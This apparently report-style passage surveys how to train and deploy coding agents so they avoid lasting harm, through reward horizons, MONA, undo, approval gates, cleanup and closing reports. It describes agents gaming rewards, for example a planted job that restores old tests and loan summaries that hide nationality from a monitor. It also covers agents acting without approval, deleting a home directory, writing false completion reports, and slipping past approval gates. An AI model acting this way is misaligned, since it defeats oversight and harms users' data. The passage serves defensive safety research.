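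They tested this with both simulated evaluators and people, on three tasks in which a model acts as a consultant. Users got better outcomes than under immediate feedback and remained highly satisfied. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over between tasks.

With a coding agent, an evaluator could see a simulated month after the task and then rate the work. The reward would then depend on a predicted consequence, so the simulation has to produce consequences with realistic probabilities. If there is a 2% chance that a colleague will need a backup the agent deleted, there is an 82% chance that ten simulated months will show no harm. A simulator that always included a disk failure that made the backup necessary would overstate the risk and teach the agent never to delete anything. Liang and colleagues expect simple simulations to fall short where a situation unfolds in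 several stages, and they propose simulations that adapt to the context and to what the user does.

### Labels for what a tool does

Often nobody has to simulate a month to know that an action is risky. Refunds, deletions and emails are hard to take back whatever happens next, so a developer can train the agent to treat them differently from the start. Kovalenko and Redchych give every tool in their simulated office and shop one of four labels, each with a rule:

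| Label | What the tool does | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates something without touching any records | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at records | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Read the record first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, contacts people or moves money | Propose the action and wait for approval |

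Another label marks tools that would duplicate their effect if called again, such as one that places an order. Each tool also lists the records it reads and writes. With this information, a program can replay an agent's calls and find every unapproved deletion, repeated payment or change to a record the agent hadn't read first. The program doesn't need a human grader, another language model or a test written for the particular task. Someone has to anticipate an error to write a task-specific test for it, such as the count of new payment requests that repaired AppWorld's tests.

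Fine-tuning on examples that follow the rules raised a small model's success on familiar office tasks from 53% to 99%. On harder tasks of unfamiliar kinds, success rose from 52% to about 80%, and violations fell from 0.15 per task to 0.003. In the shop setting, where the tools were new to the model, success rose from 74% to 83%, but payments and refunds without approval also became more common. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this regression.

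The model hadn't seen the labels during this training, which might explain why it tied its caution to the names of tools. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore wrote the labels into the tools' descriptions and varied the names in a third of the office examples. The model got only a little better at seeking approval on unfamiliar tools. Training it to avoid examples of bad actions did no better than more training on good ones.

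Labeling tools also works poorly for some agents. Many coding agents have one tool that runs any shell command, and no single label can describe both listing a folder and erasing a disk. A developer would have to label commands instead, as the rules in *RLVP* do. Even then, a fixed label on a delete command can't reflect whether another copy of the data exists.

### OpenAI's training against destructive actions

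OpenAI has described this kind of training in some detail in the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with its models. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits. As a further safeguard, it instructed the model, within its coding product, to clear up such conflicts with the user.

By July 2026, OpenAI had stopped relying on extra-cautious instructions of this kind and trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work without them. The company wanted the model to be more autonomous. Its test inserts other people's changes and data into the environment and checks whether the model preserves them. A second score also requires the model to complete the task. OpenAI reported these results:

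| Model | Preserved others' work | Preserved it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore came close to its predecessor without the cautious instructions, though it was slightly worse at preserving others' work. In 39% of runs, it left that work intact but didn't complete the task. The second score is needed because the first alone would reward an agent that did nothing.

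The training didn't prevent deletions with other causes. In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had deleted most of the files in a Mac home directory during a cleanup, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that in several such cases the model had tried to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location to point to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and switched off the product's protections.

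An agent that has learned to respect a colleague's edits can still delete them unknowingly if it has the wrong path. Training on conflicting edits teaches the agent what to preserve, but to avoid this mistake it also needs a habit such as checking where a variable points before using it in a delete command. A developer could train that habit directly with sandboxes in which the obvious cleanup command has the wrong target.

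For its next major model, OpenAI used broader training on consequential actions, along with a written policy on when to ask for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The testers made instructions ambiguous and gave different resources similar names, but always left a safe way to finish. The table shows how often each kind of bad outcome occurred:

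| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with written policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Overall rate of bad outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, Astra was much safer than Sol, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this training. Sol took no destructive actions when given the written policy, the same result as switching to Astra. The policy was less effective at stopping unauthorised messages, and Astra did far better without it than Sol did with it. OpenAI warns that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere. In a simulation based on the company's own coding work,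 Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

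## What a longer reward horizon could cost

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for code that still passes the project's tests a month after the task. This reward penalises work that breaks as soon as a colleague adds a feature. It also gives the agent a reason to influence everything else that affects the result, including the tests and the colleague.

Some researchers regard a short reward horizon as a protection, because an agent whose reward stops at the end of the task has less reason to manipulate what comes next, however capable it is.

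### What the agent could gain from the tests

Suppose honest code has a 70% chance of passing its tests a month from now, and most failures would come from colleagues who change the requirements and update the tests to match. The agent could leave a scheduled job that restores today's test files every night, which raises the chance to 95%. If the agent receives a reward of 1 when the tests pass at one month, the job raises its expected reward by 0.25. If the reward is instead computed when the task ends, the job adds nothing, because the tests pass at that point with or without it.

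Other methods look more like ordinary caution. The agent could pin every library to its current version, which prevents breakage but also blocks security updates. It could add a line to the project's instruction file telling later agents to leave its module alone. The incentive to block other people's changes in this way is the interference incentive that Krakovna and colleagues described.

The developer can stop the crudest tricks by keeping the tests on a separate machine. But a project's tests have to change when its requirements do, and the people who change them read the agent's code, comments and reports. The agent therefore still has some influence over the result.

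The safety case for a short horizon rests on three premises. The first is that training reinforces influence over the following month only if something in training depends on what happens in that month. The second is that nothing in training depends on it when the reward stops at the end of the task. The third is that a model never rewarded for such influence won't seek it for some other reason. The first premise is close to a definition, but the other two can fail.

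### The loan experiment

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) developed the case into a training method. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might first write tests that are too easy and then write code that would pass only those tests.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the reward that follows it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it trains each step only on

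$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, which ordinary reinforcement learning creates. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

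One experiment tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash with a two-step task about loan applications. The model first had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any mention of it. The first model then accepted or rejected the application from its summary alone. In the rigged data, the right answer was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones, while the applicant's finances pointed to the right answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

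With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored above 0.4. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone and then to base its decision on that tone. The monitor rarely detected this, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply lowered the first agent's score but made no difference to the MONA agent's. Both methods used the same rewards and monitor, with five training runs each. They differed only in whether the reward for the decision affected how the model learned to write summaries.

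This is good evidence that shortening the horizon can remove an incentive that nobody has detected. But the researchers designed the task to provoke this behaviour, and it has only two steps. Applying the result to the one-month example requires treating the whole coding task as one step and the month as the period after it. A task with 200 commands is a very large step, and MONA does not prevent cheating within a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

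### Where training really stops

A developer can also be wrong about where the horizon lies. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit the developer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a coding task. The incentivized episode is the period over which training puts pressure on the model to care about consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update can reflect anything that happens after training ends. It may be much shorter, but it may also be longer than the intuitive episode.

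*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The learning algorithm counts only the current round's reward, so the agent should always defect, and with a simple algorithm it did.

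The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperative agents do better over several rounds, so they are more likely to be kept and copied. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward for each round had not changed.

Another algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any such selection. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 0 per round and one that keeps defecting gets −0.5, so an algorithm that averages past rewards can estimate a higher value for cooperating, even though defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round.

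Resetting a coding agent's sandbox stops one run from improving the starting state of the next, which is the simplest way for influence beyond a task to be rewarded. Selection among models could still favour such influence. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model to users and keeps the one whose code passes the most tests a month later. That choice favours versions that influence what happens during the month, even if training rewarded each version only for results up to the end of the task. Carlsmith expects such outer loops to be weaker than direct training in general. That is plausible here, because one choice among ten gives little information about which behaviours helped.

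Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates agents among copies of the environment so that the benefits of each agent's actions go to another agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings. It worked poorly in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made click predictions more accurate but had also changed users' interests faster. A developer therefore has to test a training process for hidden incentives, since they can't be identified from the reward formula alone.

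### What a trained model cares about

A model may end up with goals that extend beyond the reward horizon, even though training rewards only what happens within it. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. In training, it would earn the same reward as a model that wants coins only within the ten minutes, unless it gets a chance to give up some of those coins for more coins afterward.

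A model may develop goals that extend beyond the episode because most goals have no time limit. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem, for example, may still have the goal of solving it after the time runs out. However, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to sacrifice reward within the episode. Developers can do this deliberately by offering the model coins later in exchange for giving up coins now, then penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith warns that this may stop working once a model understands that it is in training, because it could refuse the trade to protect its goal.

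A coding agent trained only on end-of-task tests might likewise develop a goal of preserving its code, and leave behind the scheduled job that restores the old tests. Training with a short horizon would not reward this, and would penalise it only if the verifier checked for scheduled jobs.

A short horizon also doesn't have to limit what the model can do. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers and Ji (2025) proved that, under some assumptions, an agent that has learned to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. This works if the agent takes the same actions towards a distant goal as it would towards a waypoint on the way there.

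A short horizon therefore removes one cause of goals that outlast an agent's task but leaves others in place. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit for MONA, which removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that a model won't do it. None of this shows that today's coding agents have goals that outlast their tasks.

### Indifference covers damage too

An agent that is indifferent to whether the tests change next month is also indifferent to whether a backup is missing then. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the former because people should be free to change their minds. A colleague should likewise be free to change the tests, but nobody benefits from an agent that is indifferent to deleting the colleague's data.

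*Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, similarly argues that training chatbots on ratings from a single session favours agreement and validation, even when these leave the user worse off later. If that is right, a short horizon can also reward the behaviour that causes the later harm.

### Three ways to value the month

A developer who wants the agent to take the month into account can reward what actually happens, ask an overseer for a forecast when the task ends, or penalise undesirable features of the end state. Each creates a different incentive:

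| Basis of the reward | What raises it | Effect of the job that restores the old tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tests pass a month later | Anything that makes them pass on that day | Gains 0.25 |
| An overseer's judgement when the task ends | Work that the overseer understands and expects to turn out well | Gains nothing unless it wins the overseer over |
| A penalty on the end state | Leaving fewer of the changes that the penalty counts | Loses reward if the penalty counts scheduled jobs; otherwise no effect |

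A forecast depends largely on what the overseer is asked. An overseer who understands the job and has to estimate only the chance that the tests will pass will say 95%, and the agent gets its extra 0.25. The same overseer will mark the job down if asked whether the agent has left the project in good condition.

More accurate forecasts can therefore be less safe. Carlsmith observes that training on perfect predictions of the consequences would produce the same updates as waiting for the consequences themselves. A developer could then end up training a model to pursue long-term results even though every episode was short. Farquhar and colleagues raise a related problem with prediction markets. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

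Farquhar and colleagues arrange methods of approval on a scale. At the safest end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. The next methods use forecasts of how useful the step will be to the agent, forecasts by a stronger predictor, and kinds of simulation. At the far end, the overseer watches the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight is towards that end.

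An experiment supports part of this ordering. The researchers returned to the loan task and replaced the approval score with the result of having a fixed model decide from the agent's summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed model also responded to tone. Simulating a colleague's month could have the same weakness if the agent learned which comments keep the simulated colleague from changing the agent's code.

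Relying on an overseer's understanding also means that an agent gets no credit for a good idea the overseer can't follow, such as an unusual redesign that would prevent trouble three weeks later. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in other ways.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests a learned model as the overseer. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid puzzle, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score twice. Data released with MONA show ordinary reinforcement learning cheating in 91.5% of episodes and MONA with a perfect overseer in none. Heath's best run with a learned overseer also had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. That run had 1,536 training steps,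 while the original had about a million. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

A penalty on the end state requires no forecasts, and nothing the colleague does later can change it. But if the penalty counts only scheduled jobs, an agent with the goal of keeping its code running could avoid it by putting the same commands in the project's build script. A broader penalty would cover more, but the agent could reduce it by doing less of the task.

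### Waiting for a noisy result

Even without manipulation, a real delay of a month makes training slow. If the developer had to wait for the results of each update before making the next, 100 updates would take more than eight years. The developer could start new runs every day, but each result would come from a version of the model that was a month old. Simulating the month avoids the wait, but is useful only if the simulation is realistic.

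Causes other than the agent's work also affect the result. If careful code would still pass its tests after a month 90% of the time and careless code 80%, it takes about 100 runs of each for the gap to reach twice its standard error. If library updates and colleagues' mistakes also break the tests in 30% of cases, whatever the agent did, the pass rates fall to 63% and 56%, and the same comparison takes about 390 runs of each.

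Rare harm can have too little weight even when the reward includes it. *TAP* (2026) examines tasks in which an agent can act on a request directly or check first. Acting directly takes fewer steps and is harmless in most episodes, but it causes harm in the roughly 10% that contain a hidden risk. The agents became less careful as GRPO training went on. On one benchmark, all three models ended up violating the safety constraint in almost every risky episode. Harmful episodes made up only 2% to 10% of the weight in the training objective.

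An agent that acts without checking averages 0.9 if it earns 1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. That beats an agent that always checks and earns 0.85 after a deduction for the extra steps. Extending the horizon by a month would not help if the harm it revealed were this rare and this lightly penalised. A much larger penalty would reverse the ranking, but in Bansal and colleagues' wholesale simulation, a large penalty for crashes hid the other differences between runs.

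The developer also has to work out which action caused the result. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which an agent earns a reward only if every step in a sequence is correct. The strength of the learning signal relative to noise then falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a five-step task succeeds in 33% of runs and a 20-step task in about 1%. This decline applies to an agent that keeps working throughout the month. If the agent stops when the task is done, waiting for the result adds noise but no further decisions.

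*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline in practice. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on simulated household tasks completed 76.7% of tasks that need at most four steps and 53.5% of tasks that need more than seven. Longer tasks may be harder in other ways. But between 39% and 47% of the attempts during training were partial successes, which received a reward of zero, the same as complete failures.

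A result's distance in time may matter less than how closely it depends on the agent's actions. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), agents that learned by imitation often got worse at reaching nearby goals when their training included more distant ones. But one way of mixing near and distant goals kept performance high, and adding unrelated goals lowered it for every algorithm. The paper hypothesizes that training suffers when an action carries little information about the goal. By analogy, a coding agent would learn little about its own work from a test result that mostly reflects a month of colleagues' work.

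Scoring progress along the way makes it easier to credit the actions that contributed to a result. The milestone method divides each run at intermediate achievements and compares the parts separately, which raised the share of runs that training could use from 23.7% to 82.0%. In the one-month example, the milestones could be weekly test runs. These would give the developer earlier and clearer feedback, but each would also be another result that the agent could gain from influencing.

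## Undo, approval and cleanup at deployment

A company that uses a coding agent usually can't change how the developer trained it, but it can save whatever the agent is about to overwrite, have a person approve risky commands, and stop anything the agent leaves running. These measures don't change the reward, so they don't create the incentives that come with a longer reward horizon. They also protect people from mistakes that have nothing to do with training.

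### Saving the earlier state

Undo has to be prepared before the action, so the software around the agent copies whatever the action will change, confirms that the copy exists, and only then lets the action run. Waghmare and Sufi require whoever deploys the agent to declare which state to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the copy fails, the action loses its "restorable" rating. In their file tests, the software withheld the edit every time a copy was unavailable. A saved file only makes the edit to that file reversible, not a payment or message that the same action triggers.

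In those tests, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edits. In a Git test, a colleague committed a change after the agent had committed one. The usual undo command, which steps back by one commit, removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest one blocked the undo, so the agent's mistake remained.

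Database updates allowed a more selective undo. The software saved the old value of a row and wrote it back only if nobody had changed that row since the agent's update. This worked even when someone had edited a different row, and it did nothing when someone had edited the same one. The database's rollback command couldn't reverse the update because the agent's tool had already made it permanent. Each scenario used only two small test cases, and no one edited the data during the undo.

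### How much coding agents can undo

Claude Code has an undo command called /rewind. According to Anthropic, it saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts, keeps the 100 most recent checkpoints, and deletes a session's saved files about 30 days after the last checkpoint. It tracks only the edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools. It misses files that a shell command changes or deletes, most edits by helper agents, and usually any changes people make outside Claude Code. If an agent deletes a colleague's backup with a shell command, /rewind can't restore it. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, has a similar experimental feature, which Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes as a "shadow repository".

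*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data. People rarely post about files they quickly restored, so the share among all incidents is probably lower. About 42% of the harmful cases affected files outside the project folder, which the project's version history can't restore.

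One remedy, YoloFS, is a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a staging area. The real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier snapshot.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted the result in the other three. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and Claude took this to be normal. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, though, so a missing file stood out more than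 it would in a real project.

Undo can therefore repair damage to files and records that the deployer controls, if someone notices while a copy still exists. The deleted backup is a hard case even for YoloFS. It would appear in the final review as one deleted file, perhaps among hundreds, and once the user accepts the changes, the staging area no longer protects it. If the software keeps copies for 30 days and the colleague's disk fails on day 40, the backup can no longer be restored.

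### Effects on outside systems

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a design in which the program that runs the model can only suggest actions, and a separate program checks them and carries them out. The second program saves the affected state before it deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. Fokou promises reversal only for what the system itself controls and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside it, such as sending an email. The design blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks. This main result is evidence about the checks made before an action, but not about how well the recovery works.

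When nobody can restore the earlier state, the next best option is compensation, such as refunding a mistaken charge. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that every policy permitting an external action also name the step that compensates for it. Compensation is harder when several agents work on the same records, because reversing one agent's step may disrupt another agent's later work that depends on it.

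Restoring a machine can even create new side effects. Suppose an agent emails an invoice at 10:00, and the user then restores the machine to its state at 9:55. The restore erases the agent's record of the email, so the agent may send the invoice again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this risk and notes that the software can avoid it by keeping a separate record of which actions have reached the outside world.

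Another option is to delay external actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which holding these actions in a buffer for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. Research on long-running agents has paid little attention to undo. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Asking a person first

An approval gate pauses the agent before certain actions and waits for a person to approve them. Waghmare and Sufi's gate pauses before any action that the agent couldn't exactly undo. To estimate the burden, they replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks and counted the pauses. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have paused 1,904 times. That is about 1.6 times per run, or before 22% of the agent's tool calls.

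A simpler gate that paused before every change would have paused 1,895 times, so sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of pauses. Most of the runs were customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, where the two gates paused equally often. The difference might be larger in an office where agents mostly edit private files with good backups.

Someone supervising 100 such runs would see about 157 prompts, most of them for actions they should approve. Answering them at half a minute each would take nearly 80 minutes. The replay involved no people, so it can't show whether a supervisor would still be reading the prompts by the end.

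Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many would not. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The supervisor above would reach 50 prompts before a third of the runs were over. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Real users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people review one large decision more carefully than many small ones.

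The content of the prompt matters too. In an example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. Several steps earlier, it had filled that file with raw invoice data that the user had told it not to share, so the request looks harmless by itself. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed:

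| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect had an estimated benefit of 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point benefit to a 3.8-point harm. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

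To protect the colleague's backup, a prompt would also have to show that no other copy exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, proposes showing whether an action is recoverable. In the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), however, most prompts in production consisted only of a raw command on a single line.

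### Gates that refuse by themselves

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the person with a search. Before the agent changes anything, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. It relies on a table, written by hand in advance, of which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and at what loss. It checks these rules against the current database and gives each undo step *u* a score between 0 and 1. The score of a whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

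$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

An exact reversal can score 1, a cancellation with a fee perhaps 0.81, and a message to an outsider 0. The gate refuses the action if the score is below 0.80 or if the program finds no sequence.

Kang and colleagues tried the gate with six models on the same three kinds of customer service. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, where a mistaken booking is hard to reverse. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B lost 0.24 points. For that model, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges, which a customer may well have asked for. In such a case, Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have made the customer wait briefly for approval, while a refusal by POLAR can make the whole task fail.

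Weak models may do better on these tasks simply because something stops them from acting, rather than because the program searches for an undo. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues removed so many undo rules that the gate refused nearly every change. The gain was 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules. The task score also doesn't measure prevented harm. The program looks for an undo at the moment of the action, so it can't allow for a colleague's later edits.

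Automatic gates are now in wide use. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and OpenAI's Codex has a comparable "Auto-review" mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that judges whether the user authorised an action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that these can't sway it towards a bad decision. The default rules block mass deletions, searches for usable access tokens and the installation of scheduled jobs. They therefore cover the main steps of the PocketOS deletion and the nightly job that empties the wrong folder.

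This gate missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and 17% in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate in the earlier test could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised, for example by taking a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

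Approval can prevent a later consequence if a single command causes it and someone can recognise the risk before the command runs. Of the remedies here, only approval can stop an email for good. It does little about duplicates, because a second payment request looks as legitimate as the first. It also does little about poor code, because Claude Code's gate allows edits inside the project without checking them. Approval can't catch a forgotten server either, because starting the server was fine and the mistake was failing to stop it, which leaves no command to refuse.

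### Stopping what the agent started

To clean up, the software has to keep track of which processes belong to the agent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes how OpenDev, an open-source coding tool, does this. OpenDev compares each shell command with 16 patterns typical of servers and runs any match in the background. It gives each background task an identifier and an output file, and it records whether the task is running, completed, failed or killed. To stop a task, OpenDev signals the whole process group to quit, including any helper processes the task has started. After five seconds, it forces any processes still running to end.

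OpenDev also stops commands that produce no output for 60 seconds or run for 600 seconds. An early version had one fixed limit, which killed every development server, since servers are supposed to keep running. A requested server therefore needs its own end time, but a generous default time limit is enough for other background jobs. A one-day limit would have ended the two endless scripts that the agent Ash left behind, without anyone having to remember them.

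Muku acknowledges that MemMux can't detect a process that breaks away from its parent before MemMux first records it. More broadly, *Ring-0 by Default* points out that long-lived background tasks, scheduled jobs and loops have no common register or shutdown method. Tracking local processes also misses any server that the agent rents from a cloud company.

A final inventory can catch some of what the agent leaves behind. When the agent finishes, the software compares the machine and any connected accounts with their state at the start and lists every new file, record, process, scheduled job and rented server. Someone then decides whether to keep each item and for how long. The list has to come from the operating system and the outside services, because the agent may be wrong about what it left. Claude Code, for example, reported to the agent that background tasks had stopped when they were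 still running.

Cleanup can limit the consequences of processes that keep running or resources that keep costing money. It can't undo what a process has already done, and stopping a process that someone relies on is a new side effect.

### What a closing report should contain

The next person or agent needs the results of that inventory. A useful closing report lists:

- changes to files and records, including those outside the project
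- everything still running, with its end time and the command that stops it
- actions that nobody can undo, and deletions with the location and expiry date of any saved copy
- the last test command and its result
- anything the agent couldn't confirm

If the report records that the agent deleted a colleague's backup and that a copy exists until 30 June, the colleague can save the copy by then, even if they don't need it yet.

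*Handoff Debt* (2026), which studies agents that take over interrupted tasks, gives an example of such a note. The note separates facts that the software recorded, such as the changed files and the last test result, from the previous agent's account of the problem. The recorded facts show that a test still fails. An agent with acceptance bias needs this kind of evidence because it may otherwise mistake unfinished work for finished work.

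*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports agents wrote by themselves mentioned about one action in eleven. A reader could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log from them. A good summary should omit most actions, because many are look-ups. But the reports were no more or less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader can't tell from a thin report that something is wrong.

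In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records. All nine claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. Some of the false reports claimed success for code that had never run in its final form. A reader with limited time should therefore start with the claims of success and rerun the tests they name. A passing test doesn't show that the rest of the report is accurate, because a report can misdescribe files or give a wrong technical explanation even when the task succeeded (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026).

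*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a way to measure gaps in an agent's report by comparing how well questions about the state of a task can be answered from the report and from the full record. A company could do the same with questions such as "What is still running?" and "Which files can't be restored?"

A report helps with consequences that happen because somebody didn't know something, but it can't include what nobody could have known at the time. Even a complete list of the agent's edits to parse_crontab wouldn't have shown that later code would need the old name.
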